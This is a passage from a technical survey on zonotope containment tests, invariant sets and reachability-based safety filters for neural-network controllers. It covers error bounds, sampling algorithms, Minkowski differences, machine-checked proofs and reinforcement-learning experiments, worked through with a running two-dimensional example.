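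By the exactness condition of Kulmburg and colleagues, T = r if all columns of an optimal dual solution are equal up to sign. The running example meets this condition because y = (0.5, 0) for all four generators is optimal. Its outer sum is 0.75 + 0 + 0.25 = 1 and its inner sum is 0.8625. In the three-dimensional example, y1, y2 and y3 point in three different directions, so that solution does not meet the condition.

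The condition can only be checked after solving the program. If the test fails (T exceeds 1) and the columns agree up to sign, the outer set does not contain the inner one. If they disagree, the failure is inconclusive, because another optimal solution may have columns that agree.

An outer parallelotope always has an optimal solution that meets the condition. Its matrix K is invertible, so the dual program can be written with the vectors zj = Kᵀyj instead of yj. The constraint is then that the largest absolute entries in each of the p rows of the matrix with columns z1 to zm add up to at most 1. A linear function on this region reaches its maximum at a corner, where the matrix has a single nonzero row, whose entries are all 1 or −1. The zj are therefore equal up to sign, and so are the yj.

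The original program gives the same result more directly. When K is invertible, Γ = K⁻¹G is the only solution, so the test stays exact even though the coefficients are restricted to an affine rule. The row sums are the half-widths that the exact parallelotope check compares with 1.

### How far T can exceed the exact factor

For general zonotopes, Kulmburg and colleagues prove that

r ≤ T ≤ √m · r.

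The upper bound follows from results on matrix norms, but a short argument with random signs also proves it. We start with an optimal dual solution, for which M1 + … + Mp ≤ 1 and the left side equals T. We then choose signs s1 to sm by fair coin flips and combine the vectors into one direction, y = s1y1 + … + smym.

Averaged over the choices of signs, |gj·y| is at least gj·yj. This is because multiplying gj·y by sj does not change its absolute value, and the average of sj(gj·y) is gj·yj because the other terms cancel. The inner set's support function in the direction y is therefore at least T on average. The average of |ki·y| is at most the square root of (ki·y1)² + … + (ki·ym)², which is at most √m·Mi, so the outer set's support function is at most √m on average. So for at least one choice of signs, the ratio of the inner to the outer support function is at least T/√m, and r is at least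 this ratio.

The bound implies that a factor above √m disproves containment. Between 1 and √m the test is inconclusive, and this range can be wide. The relaxed set in the running example has six generators before merging, so √m is about 2.45. Merging the parallel generators lowers √m to 2 without changing T or r. For a reachable set with 600 generators, T would have to exceed 24.5 to disprove containment.

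After an inconclusive result, a verifier can also draw random signs, form y, and compare the two support functions at y, which takes only m + p inner products once y is known. If the inner set's value is larger, the outer set does not contain the inner one, even if T is far below √m.

Kulmburg and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the error below a constant factor in every case unless NP = RP, which is widely conjectured to be false. RP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors in one direction only. They also remark that current algorithms seem to perform better than these results suggest.

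### Measured accuracy

*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* reports much smaller errors in experiments than the bound allows. Sadraddini and Tedrake generated over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, with at most 12 generators each. For each containment problem, they computed the largest scale at which the inner set fits and the largest at which the test passes. The loss is the relative difference between the two scales, 1 − r/T.

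The loss was below 0.01 in nearly 98 per cent of cases and never exceeded 0.1. With 12 generators, the √m bound allows a loss of up to 0.71. A loss of at most 0.1 means T is at most 1.11 times r, so on these samples the test would have accepted any inner set that fits with a margin of 10 per cent.

The sets in a verification run differ from random samples of this size because they can have hundreds of generators, many of them nearly parallel. The loss also tended to grow with the dimension, though not strongly. Sadraddini and Tedrake expect that it may become significant above ten dimensions. They could not measure it there because they needed all the corners to find the true scale. In two dimensions, they never found a containment that the test misses.

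One of their planar examples shows how precise the approximate test can be. The two zonotopes have different centres, and the facet test gives r = 1 exactly, so the inner set touches the boundary of the outer one. The approximate test still passes. Removing the generator (2, −2) from the outer zonotope raises r to 1.8, and the approximate test fails, as it should.

The general version of the test, for linear images of arbitrary polytopes, can be much looser. A zonotope always passes the test against itself, since Γ can be the identity matrix. Sadraddini and Tedrake's sum of a triangle and a thin box does not pass against itself until the inner copy is shrunk to 0.68 of its size. If the outer set is the convex hull of a list of points, the test can accept nothing larger than a single point. The good results for zonotopes therefore do not carry over to safe regions stored in these other forms.

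### Adaptive Gaussian sampling

Eisenbrand and colleagues instead use an algorithm that only requires testing whether a single point lies in the outer set. For an outer zonotope, this test is the linear program from the previous section. If the outer set does not contain the inner one, some inequality a·x ≤ h holds throughout the outer set but fails at a point of the inner set. Because a is unknown, the algorithm has to produce points of the inner set that lie far out in any given direction with reasonable probability.

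Adding up the inner generators with random signs does this badly when many of them are parallel, as in the previous section's example of an interval. The algorithm therefore proceeds in rounds, with both sets centred at zero:

1. It changes coordinates so that the generators, weighted by their lengths, spread roughly evenly over all directions.
2. It draws a random vector z from a normal distribution and computes ti = z·vi/(Cλ‖vi‖) for each generator vi. The constant C is at least 64, and λ starts at the natural logarithm of the dimension n.
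3. It cuts off every ti at −1 and 1 and uses the results as coefficients, which gives a point of the inner zonotope.
4. It divides each generator with |ti| > 1 by |ti|, adjusts the coordinates, halves λ, and starts the next round, until λ falls below 1.

Step 4 shortens the generators most closely aligned with z so that others have more influence in later rounds. Eisenbrand and colleagues first had a simpler algorithm with a slightly weaker guarantee, and report that they used ChatGPT Astra to develop the adaptive rescaling.

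For any fixed direction, each run has a probability of at least c/(n log⁴ n) of producing a point that reaches at least c√(log n/n) of the inner set's full extent in that direction, where c is a small constant. After on the order of n log⁴ n · log(1/δ) runs, the algorithm either finds a point of the inner set outside the outer set or reports that the outer set contains the inner set once the outer set is enlarged by a factor of (2/η)√(n/log n), where η is another small constant. This report is false with probability at most δ.

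The √(n/log n) factor depends on the dimension n, whereas the √m bound depends on the number of inner generators m. In ten dimensions with 500 inner generators, √m is 22.4 and √(n/log n) is 2.1. Eisenbrand and colleagues also prove that no method that only tests polynomially many points can achieve a slower-growing factor. If every tested point lies in the outer set, we know only that the outer set contains their convex hull, which is much smaller than the inner zonotope in high dimensions. This limit does not apply to an algorithm that uses the outer generators directly.

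The comparison leaves out the constant 2/η. The proof requires 64C√η to be below 1/2, and with C = 64 this puts η below 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the guaranteed factor is over 100 million in any dimension. The theorem describes how the error grows with the dimension, and its constants are not meant for practical use.

The value of C also matters when running the algorithm. In ten dimensions with C = 64, the ti are typically around 0.01, so the sampled points stay close to the centre and step 4 almost never shortens a generator. Eisenbrand and colleagues describe a variant with the same guarantee that keeps only the sign of each ti and returns a corner of the inner zonotope. This variant is better for finding violations.

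| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| T ≤ 1 | contained, with Γ as the proof |
| T between 1 and √m | undecided, unless the dual columns agree up to sign |
| T above √m | not contained |
| Sampling finds a point outside | not contained, with the point as the proof |
| Sampling finds no such point | contained in a much larger copy of the outer set, with error probability at most δ |

A safety proof needs a "yes" that is certain to be correct, which only the first row provides. Sampling could support a "yes" for the original outer set only if we first enlarged the inner set by the guaranteed factor, and even then the answer could be wrong with probability δ. More runs can make δ arbitrarily small but not zero, because the error comes from the algorithm's random draws.

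## Proving safety for all future time

Checking the reachable sets at steps 0 to N can prove safety only for those steps. Most controllers run for far more steps than anyone can compute, so a proof for unlimited time has to rely on a finite number of steps. Containment checks make such a proof possible because the loop follows the same rule at every step.

### Invariant sets and re-entry

Let F(X) again be the set of all next states from X under any disturbance in W. A set Ω is robustly invariant if F(Ω) lies inside Ω. If Ω also contains the initial set and lies inside the safe region, the system stays safe forever. Only the first of these three containments involves the dynamics, and it covers a single step, but the difficulty is finding an Ω that satisfies all three.

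A re-entry proof doesn't require finding Ω. The verifier starts with an enclosure E(0) that contains the initial set, computes E(1), E(2) and so on, and checks whether each of these lies inside E(0). If some E(k) does, and E(0) to E(k−1) all lie inside the safe region, the system is safe for all future time.

To prove this, let V be the union of E(0) to E(k−1). Any state in V lies in some E(j), so its next state lies in E(j+1), whatever the disturbance. If j + 1 is less than k, E(j+1) is part of V. If j + 1 equals k, E(j+1) is E(k), which lies inside E(0) and so inside V. The state therefore never leaves V, and all of V is safe. V is a robust invariant set, usually a nonconvex one.

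The same argument works if E(k) lies inside any earlier enclosure, not just E(0). This helps when the system leaves its initial set and never returns, such as when a vehicle drives to a target and stays near it. Kulmburg and colleagues describe finding such fixed points of a reachability computation as one use of containment tests.

Both kinds of proof assume that the dynamics, the network and W stay the same at every step. If the network is retrained while the system is in use, the proof has to be redone.

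### The running example

With the exact law u = −z, the set R(2) has half-widths 0.9125 and 0.775, so it lies inside the initial box, whose half-widths are 1. R(1) lies inside the safe region. The loop is therefore safe at all future times. The proof needs two steps because R(1) reaches x1 = 1.35, outside the initial box.

With the relaxed network, the enclosure has half-widths 1.934 and 1.694 at step 2 and leaves the safe region at step 5 without first returning to the initial box. The proof therefore fails, although the controller is the same. It also fails if bounding boxes replace the exact sets at every step, because the half-width in x1 then never falls below 1.35 after the first step.

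An invariant set can also prove safety, but the outer zonotope of the previous sections, with generators (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), is not invariant. The exact law maps these generators to (1.125, −0.75), (0.75, 0) and (0.125, −0.25). Their first entries add up to 2, and the disturbance adds 0.1, so the successor reaches x1 = 2.1, while the zonotope extends only to 2. The state (2, 1) lies in the zonotope and actually leaves the safe region, since w1 = 0.1 takes it to x1 = 2.1.

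Rescaling the zonotope doesn't help, because a copy scaled by s reaches 2s and its successor reaches 2s + 0.1. No box works either. A box with half-widths a and b would need 0.75a + 0.5b + 0.1 ≤ a and 0.5a + 0.1 ≤ b. The first condition requires a ≥ 2b + 0.4 and the second requires a ≤ 2b − 0.2, so they can't both hold.

The hexagon Ω with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) is invariant under the exact law, contains the initial box and lies inside the safe region. Its inequalities are |x1| ≤ 2, |x2| ≤ 2 and |x1 + x2| ≤ 2. Under the exact law, the successor of Ω satisfies |x1| ≤ 1.6, |x2| ≤ 1.1 and |x1 + x2| ≤ 1.2, which places it inside Ω. Ω contains the initial box because the box is generated by (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two generators of Ω.

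If the verifier relaxes the network once for all of Ω, the check fails again, and it would fail for every other set in the safe region that is centred at zero. Let h be the half-width of z on such a set. Each step adds an error of up to h/2 to u. Adding up the effects on z of all earlier errors and disturbances shows that an invariant set needs h ≥ 0.257 + 0.960h, so h would have to exceed 6, but it is at most 3 in the safe region.

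The proof works again once Ω is split. Halving the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives four zonotopes that together cover Ω, and the successor of each only has to lie within Ω as a whole. The table gives the largest absolute values in the successor, which must all be at most 2. The two pieces left out are mirror images of those shown.

| Set and treatment of the network | Range of z | x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 |
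|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ω, exact law | −2 to 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Ω, relaxed | −2 to 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Piece with centre (0.5, 0.5), relaxed | −0.5 to 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Piece with centre (−0.5, 0.5), relaxed | −1 to 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.85 |

Splitting suits invariance checks better than long runs, because an invariance check ends after one step, before new disturbances can widen the pieces again.

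### Searching for an invariant zonotope by optimisation

An invariance check uses the unknown set as both the inner and the outer set. The linear-programming test then multiplies the set's unknown generators by the unknown Γ, so it is no longer linear.

For a linear loop, fixing the directions of the generators removes this difficulty. Let the columns of K be the chosen directions and let s1 to sp be the unknown lengths, placed on the diagonal of a matrix S. The zonotope has generators KS, and its successor has generators MKS and D, where D contains the generators of W. With all centres at zero, the test requires KSΓ = [MKS D], and the absolute values in each row of Γ may add up to at most 1. Writing Θ for SΓ turns this into

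KΘ = [MKS D], |θi1| + |θi2| + … ≤ si for every row i.

These conditions are linear in Θ and the lengths. The requirements that the zonotope contain the initial set and lie inside the safe region can also be written as linear conditions, so a single linear program either finds suitable lengths or shows that none pass the test. For the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), setting all three lengths to 1 is a solution. With a neural network in the loop, the relaxation errors also depend on the lengths, and the problem is generally not linear.

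*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimisation method of this kind that also handles nonlinear systems. The method represents the unknown set and its successor as zonotopes, imposes the linear-programming test as a constraint, and maximises the set's volume. *Scalable Robust Controller Synthesis for Computing Safe Sets* (Gruber, 2024) also combines reachability analysis with convex optimisation, and computes safe sets of either minimum or maximum volume. Gruber reports that other approaches typically take time exponential in the dimension or are too conservative.

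These methods choose the control inputs together with the set. The result is a robust control invariant set, meaning that from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the next state inside. This doesn't prove that a given network chooses such an input. Ensuring that it does requires a separate check or a safeguard at run time.

Hellwig and colleagues use a definition that also covers the time between samples. The state must be back in the invariant set at the next sampling instant, but until then it only has to stay in the safe region. Requiring it to stay in the invariant set throughout would rule out sets that are safe.

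### Working backwards from the safe region

Another approach starts with the safe region K0 and removes every state from which the system could leave it. A state x is kept if Mx + w lies in K0 for every w in W, which means Mx lies in the Minkowski difference K0 ⊖ W. The remaining states form K1, and the procedure repeats with K1 in place of K0. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the largest robust invariant set in the safe region.

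In the example, K0 ⊖ W is the box ±1.9. The first round adds the inequality |0.75x1 + 0.5x2| ≤ 1.9, which cuts off the corners at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The second round would add |0.3125x1 + 0.375x2| ≤ 1.775, but the left side never exceeds 1.375 in the safe box, so the procedure stops. The largest invariant set covers 94 per cent of the safe box, compared with 75 per cent for Ω. This example is unusually easy. According to Hellwig and colleagues, the procedure usually doesn't stop after finitely many rounds, and its set operations limit it to low dimensions.

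### Why the Minkowski difference is awkward

For a zonotope K, computing K ⊖ W exactly generally requires the facets of K, and the result may not be a zonotope. Althoff proves the second point with a three-dimensional example. K has generators (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The set to be subtracted has generators (−1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all divided by 3. Lowering the offsets of K by the support function of this set leaves

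|x1|, |x2|, |x3| ≤ 4/3, |x1 − x2| ≤ 2/3, |x1 − x3| ≤ 2/3.

Every facet of a zonotope is a zonotope and so has a centre of symmetry. The facet at x2 = 4/3 has none, because it is a trapezoid whose parallel sides have different lengths, 4/3 and 2/3.

Losing the generators matters because each backward step then applies linear maps and, if the input can be chosen, a Minkowski sum. In Althoff's experiments, a general polytope toolbox took 548 seconds to compute one difference of six-dimensional zonotopes of order 2, while his own conversion took 0.008 seconds. But in four or more dimensions, adding another set to the result in halfspace form took over two hours or ran out of memory.

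His remedy keeps the generators of K but shortens them. A linear program chooses the scaling factors so that no offset exceeds its exact value, which gives a zonotope inside the true difference. This inner approximation is sound because it only discards states that might have been safe. In the plane, the result is exact. When every generator of W is parallel to a generator of K and no longer than it, subtracting the lengths also gives the exact difference. For the outer zonotope of the example, this subtraction gives the generators (1.4, 0), (0, 1.4) and (0.5, −0.5).

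This method becomes slow in higher dimensions because the zonotopes have more facets. It took 89 seconds on average for six-dimensional zonotopes of order 8. A faster variant subtracts W from a part of K just large enough to contain W, then adds back the rest of K. It took 0.077 seconds but kept only about 54 per cent of the volume that the slower method found. The method in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* avoids facets by using the linear-programming test. It took 2.7 seconds and kept about 88 per cent, but only after Althoff weighted each generator by its length in the objective. Without the weights, it kept almost none of the set.

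### Constrained zonotopes and larger systems

Constrained zonotopes allow exact intersections, linear maps and sums, so the difference is the only step of the backward computation that needs an approximation. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2025) gives a formula for an inner approximation that requires no optimisation solver. The formula expresses the disturbance generators as combinations of the generators of K, with coefficients from a least-squares problem. The absolute values of the coefficients in row i sum to the share of generator i that the disturbance can use, and the method shortens generator i by this share. If any share exceeds 1, the approximation is empty, even though the true difference may not be.

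For the example's outer zonotope, the shares are 0.067, 0.067 and 0.036. The shortened generators are (1.4, 0), (0, 1.4) and (0.482, −0.482), very close to the exact result. The small loss arises because least squares spreads the disturbance over all three generators, although the first two would be enough.

With this formula, Vinod and colleagues computed a 20-step set for a linear system with 100 state variables in under 15 seconds. The size of the set's description grows linearly with the number of steps and doesn't depend on the disturbance set. They also tested a model with two states, position and velocity, over 20 steps. With a disc as the disturbance set, the method took 0.012 seconds and found 97 per cent of the exact area, which took 2.0 seconds to compute with polytopes. With an off-centre ellipse, it found 77 per cent. When they first enclosed the disturbance set in a zonotope,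 the method found 70 per cent for the disc and 37 per cent for the ellipse. An earlier method that solves a linear program at each step took about 1.5 seconds on the same zonotopes and found 67 and 22 per cent.

These sets contain the states from which suitable inputs can keep the system safe for 20 steps and bring it to a target set at the end. They guarantee safety after that only if the target set is robust control invariant. In that case, suitable inputs can keep the state in the target set forever, so permanent safety is possible from anywhere in the 20-step set, which is much larger than the target set.

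### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers compute with rounded numbers. In the re-entry proof of the example, rounding is harmless in practice, since R(2) reaches 0.9125 and the limit is 1. Rounding matters for the largest invariant set, because the successor reaches exactly the limit of x1 = 2. The number 0.1 has no exact binary representation, so rounding can change whether the comparison succeeds. A slightly smaller invariant set with some margin is easier to certify. Interval arithmetic makes the computed bounds rigorous by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

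Linear-programming solvers also return a Γ that satisfies the equations only up to a tolerance. Exact rational arithmetic would avoid this error but is orders of magnitude slower, according to Hellwig and colleagues. They prove a containment condition that allows for the error. Let ε be a bound on the absolute row sums of KΓ − G, where K and G hold the outer and inner generators. Let K⁺ be a matrix with KK⁺ = I, and let κ be its largest absolute row sum. The outer zonotope contains the inner one if the equation for the centres holds exactly and every row sum in the test is at most 1 − εκ.

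To see why, let R = G − KΓ be the error. Then K(Γ + K⁺R) = KΓ + R = G, so Γ + K⁺R satisfies the equation exactly. Its row sums exceed those of Γ by at most εκ, so they are still at most 1. For the hexagon Ω and the exact law, there is a Γ with row sums 0.85, 0.35 and 0.75, and κ can be 1. The proof would therefore still hold with an error of up to 0.15, which is far larger than a solver's usual error.

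### Machine-checked proofs

Programming errors are harder to exclude than rounding errors. Hellwig and colleagues consider that proving highly optimised reachability software correct would take too much work. Their pipeline instead checks the software's output in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete control decisions.

The pipeline first rounds the proposed zonotope to rational numbers. KeYmaera X then computes a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in time and the initial state together with a proven bound on its distance from the true solution. Approximating the polynomial linearly and bounding the remainder gives a zonotope that contains the state after one sampling period, and a similar zonotope contains the states throughout the period. The remaining step is to prove zonotope containments. The prover's general decision procedure for real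 arithmetic is far too slow for this because the sets usually have ten to twenty generators, so a numerical solver supplies Γ and the prover only checks the condition with the error margin.

Hellwig and colleagues extend safety to unlimited time with a proof rule that they derive inside the prover's logic. The rule has two premises about a single sampling period: the state stays in the safe region throughout, and some permitted input is available again at the end. If both hold, the system is safe for any number of periods, by induction over the control loop.

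They applied the pipeline to a point mass and a jet engine model, each with two states. For the jet engine, the proven error bound is about 0.029 after one sampling period, or 14 per cent of the limit of 0.2 on each state. For the point mass, the bound grows by only about 10⁻⁶ per second. The example's specification includes a disturbance that can change the position by 0.1 metres per second, which is too large for this bound to cover, and the system model in the proof rules has no disturbance term. The published certified bounds for the point mass therefore cover only undisturbed motion.

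Neither example is a complete machine-checked proof. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containments by eye in a plot, and note that their containment rule could supply the formal proof. They report no run times, so the time the prover would take on these examples or on larger systems is unknown.

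## Enforcing containment during training and operation

The proofs in the previous sections concern a finished network, and they fail when the enclosure of that network is too loose. A safety filter doesn't need this enclosure because it checks each action the network proposes. At each step, it computes the set of possible next states under the proposed action and accepts the action only if this set lies inside an invariant safe set. Otherwise it applies the nearest action that passes. The network can be any size because the filter uses only its output, a single number or a short list of numbers.

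### Filtering one action

Suppose the actuator in the example allows u between −2 and 2. The safe set is the hexagon Ω from the previous section, given by |x1| ≤ 2, |x2| ≤ 2 and |x1 + x2| ≤ 2. Ω is invariant under the law u = −z, so from every state in Ω at least one action keeps the system there.

If the current state is known, the next states under an action u form a box with centre (x1 + x2 + 0.5u, x2 + u) and half-widths 0.1. This box lies in Ω exactly when

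|x1 + x2 + 0.5u| ≤ 1.9, |x2 + u| ≤ 1.9 and |x1 + 2x2 + 1.5u| ≤ 1.8.

At the state (1, 1), these conditions and the actuator limit allow every u from −2 to −0.8. The example's network outputs −1.5, which the filter leaves unchanged. If a badly trained network outputs 0, the filter applies −0.8 instead.

### The projection as an optimisation problem

In higher dimensions, Ω can have too many facets to list. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, therefore build the linear-programming test, a sufficient condition for containment, into the search for the nearest action. Let Ω have centre d and generators K, let u be the proposed action, and let the next states under an action v have centre c(v) and generators G. The filter solves

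minimise ½‖v − u‖² over v, Γ and b

subject to KΓ = G, Kb = c(v) − d, v ∈ U,

and |γi1| + … + |γim| + |bi| ≤ 1 for every row i,

where U is the set of actions that the actuator allows. For a linear model, the action only shifts the next set, so c(v) is linear in v and G is constant. All constraints are then linear, provided that U is a polytope, and the problem is a convex quadratic program with a unique best action.

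For the state (1, 1) and the proposal 0, the program returns v = −0.8. The generators of Ω are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the centre of the next set, (1.6, 0.2), has coefficients b = (0.9, 0.9, 0.7). The disturbance uses another 0.1 of each of the first two generators, so the row sums are 1, 1 and 0.7. The first two are at the limit of 1, and no action closer to 0 passes.

The test is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so it could reject every action at a state where a safe one exists. This cannot happen in Ω if the same test has already proved Ω invariant under a linear control law that respects the actuator limits. The matrix Γ from that proof gives valid coefficients for each state in Ω, so that law's action always passes.

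### What the filter guarantees

If the state is in Ω, at least one action passes the filter, and the next state is also in Ω. By induction, a filtered system that starts in Ω is in Ω at every sampling instant, even if the network is untrained. The filter can therefore run both during training and afterwards.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every real disturbance lies in W.
- The model is correct, or G includes a bound on its error, as in the work of Walter and colleagues.
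- The filter knows the current state, or it adds the measurement error to the set of next states.
- The solver finishes before the next action is due, or a safe fallback is available.

The guarantee covers the network and the filter together, so it no longer holds if the filter is removed after training. The network alone may still be unsafe. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' experiments with a simulated quadrotor, the filter changed the trained network's action an average of 194 times per run, and each run appears to have had 200 steps.

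### Two shields from 2022

Two earlier designs work with obstacles directly instead of an invariant zonotope. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) computes one reachable set for all available actions. It stores this set as a polynomial zonotope that keeps the action's coefficients as symbols, so each point in the set can be traced to the action that leads there. Each inequality that defines an obstacle then becomes a polynomial condition on the action.

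The reachable set avoids an obstacle if it lies beyond any one of the obstacle's faces, so the program needs a binary variable for each face, which makes it a mixed-integer program with polynomial constraints. Enclosing the set in an ordinary zonotope makes the constraints linear and the program much faster to solve, but it excludes some safe actions. The shield plans over a finite horizon and replans before the horizon ends. The program doesn't require the plan to end in an invariant set, so it does not by itself guarantee that a safe plan will exist when the shield replans.

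Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, compute zonotopes without a model, using 500 recorded time steps, a known zonotope bounding the noise, and a bound on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another. If the planned motion might hit an obstacle, the method adjusts the plan by gradient descent. Every accepted plan ends with the robot stopped, so if no new plan passes in time, the robot can finish the old one. A robot that can remain stopped is safe indefinitely among static obstacles, so the stopped state is a simple invariant set.

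In four simulated tasks, robots with this filter had no collisions, while robots using the same learning algorithm without it collided in 11.4 to 63 per cent of cases. The filtered robots also earned higher average rewards in all four tasks. The proof assumes that the bound on the dynamics is correct, but Selim and colleagues estimated this bound from data and found by experiment that 500 time steps were enough. The absence of collisions in simulation doesn't establish that the bound is correct.

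### Where the projection sits during training

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its parameters to increase the total, called the return. The rule it learns is called the policy. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict the return.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with a filter. Environment projection treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm doesn't change. Policy projection makes the filter the last layer of the policy, and training differentiates through the optimisation problem. They prove that the best achievable return is the same for both. For some algorithms that choose actions at random, the parameter updates are also identical.

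The two ways differ for deterministic policies because projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. At (1, 1) in the example, every proposal above −0.8 leads to −0.8, so the proposals 0 and 1.5 get the same reward. In environment projection, an accurate critic is therefore flat in this range and gives no direction for improvement, although an inaccurate critic may still have a useful slope. In policy projection, the derivative of the filter is exactly zero. With several action variables, the derivative is zero only in directions perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions.

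A common remedy in environment projection is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions. Policy projection can add the same distance to the training loss. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, which predicts the sum of future penalties and so accounts for the later consequences of proposing an unsafe action.

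They tested these variants with TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, on four simulated tasks. The table gives mean returns; values closer to zero are better. For the three variants with a remedy, it gives the return for the best of four penalty weights. The last column compares the training time of plain policy projection with that of plain environment projection.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic | Relative time |
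|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without a remedy, policy projection did clearly worse in three of the four tasks, and some of its training runs did not converge. With a remedy, significance tests showed that at least one version of policy projection always matched or beat environment projection with a penalty. However, many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, and picking the best weight afterwards favours the variants that have a weight. Environment projection is the sensible starting point because it is several times faster and needs no change to the algorithm.

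Penalties also have to be chosen carefully. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the filter's interventions from about 17 per run to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 because the policy had learned to stay too far from the limits.

### Gradients through the filter

Walter and colleagues study training that depends even more on the filter's derivatives. A differentiable simulator computes how the reward changes with each action, so the algorithm does not have to estimate this from trials. The filter sits between the policy and the simulator, so its derivative multiplies the reward's. If the filter's derivative is zero, the step provides no information for learning.

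The ray mask is an alternative to projection that moves every action towards the centre of the safe actions. It multiplies each action's distance from the centre by the ratio of the safe range to the full range in that direction. In the example at (1, 1), the safe actions run from −2 to −0.8, so their centre is −1.4.

| Proposed action | After projection | After the ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.8 | −0.89 |
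| 0 | −0.8 | −1.15 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.33 |
| −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The ray mask maps different proposals to different actions, so the derivative is never zero, but it also changes actions that were already safe, such as −1. It also takes more computation than projection. In the pendulum task, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection as without a filter, and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. Most of the ray mask's extra time goes into finding the centre of the set of safe actions, because that set is known only through the containment constraint.

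### Do filters harm learning?

The main objection to safety filters is that loose sets block safe actions, so the controller learns less or learns the wrong thing. Walter and colleagues trained controllers with and without filters, using SHAC, which needs a differentiable simulator, and two standard algorithms that do not, SAC and PPO. The table gives mean returns over ten runs, excluding those that did not converge. The returns are not comparable with those of Markgraf and colleagues.

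| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Building energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Building energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
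| Building energy | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

Projection raised the mean return in five of the nine cases and lowered it in three. The ray mask also raised it in five and lowered it in three, but not in the same cases. Filters helped PPO most in the two balancing tasks, where the safe set surrounds the target position, so the filter steers the search towards good states. They harmed SAC on the pendulum because SAC relies on the probability of the action it chose, but the simulator executed a different action.

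SHAC did worse on the quadrotor because projection removed part of the derivative. Adding the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions to SHAC's loss function brought the return back to about the level of unfiltered training. This fix did not require changing the sets, so this part of the harm came from how the filter was connected to the learning algorithm.

But loose sets block many actions. If the example's filter assumes disturbances of up to 0.5 instead of 0.1, the safe actions at (1, 1) shrink from [−2, −0.8] to [−2, −1.33]. The filter then accepts 17 per cent of the actuator's range instead of 30 per cent.

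In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect on a small drone flying through a canyon in a laboratory. As the canyon narrowed, air reflected from the walls disturbed the drone more. They compared a version of the filter that used a fixed worst-case disturbance bound with one that predicted the bound for the next few steps from recent states, actions and disturbances. Whenever the filter rejected an action, a conventional controller took over and the network did not train on that step, so each rejection also reduced the training data.

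Over five flights with each version, the filter accepted 25 per cent of actions in the canyon with the worst-case bound and 63 per cent with the predicted one. Both figures are averages over small squares of floor area, so a square that the drone crossed once counts as much as one where it hovered. A tighter disturbance bound can therefore more than double the share of actions accepted. The experiment did not test whether the extra data produces a better controller. The network only learned to imitate the conventional controller, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues leave the effect on performance to future work.

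The drone's filter did accept a higher share of actions, but its check does not prove that those actions were safe. The filter checks that the drone could return to its current state, but no controller can return to one exact state under every disturbance. The paper's definition of the Minkowski difference avoids an empty result by requiring the return to succeed for only some disturbance, whereas a safety guarantee requires it to succeed for all of them.

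### When the disturbance exceeds its bound

The induction behind the filter fails as soon as one disturbance lies outside W. Projection makes this more serious, because the nearest safe action usually places the set of next states against the boundary of Ω. A disturbance slightly larger than W allows can then push the state out if it acts in the wrong direction.

In the example, the filter replaces the proposed action 0 at (1, 1) with −0.8, which leads to (1.6, 0.2) without disturbance. If both disturbances are 0.15, above the bound of 0.1, the state moves to (1.75, 0.35) instead. This state is outside Ω, since x1 + x2 is 2.1, but still in the safe region. Any action from −2 to −0.43 then leads back into Ω, so the filter can recover. If w1 is 0.45, however, x1 reaches 2.05 and the system leaves the safe region at once. With the original network's action, −1.5, w1 would have to exceed 0.75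 for this to happen.

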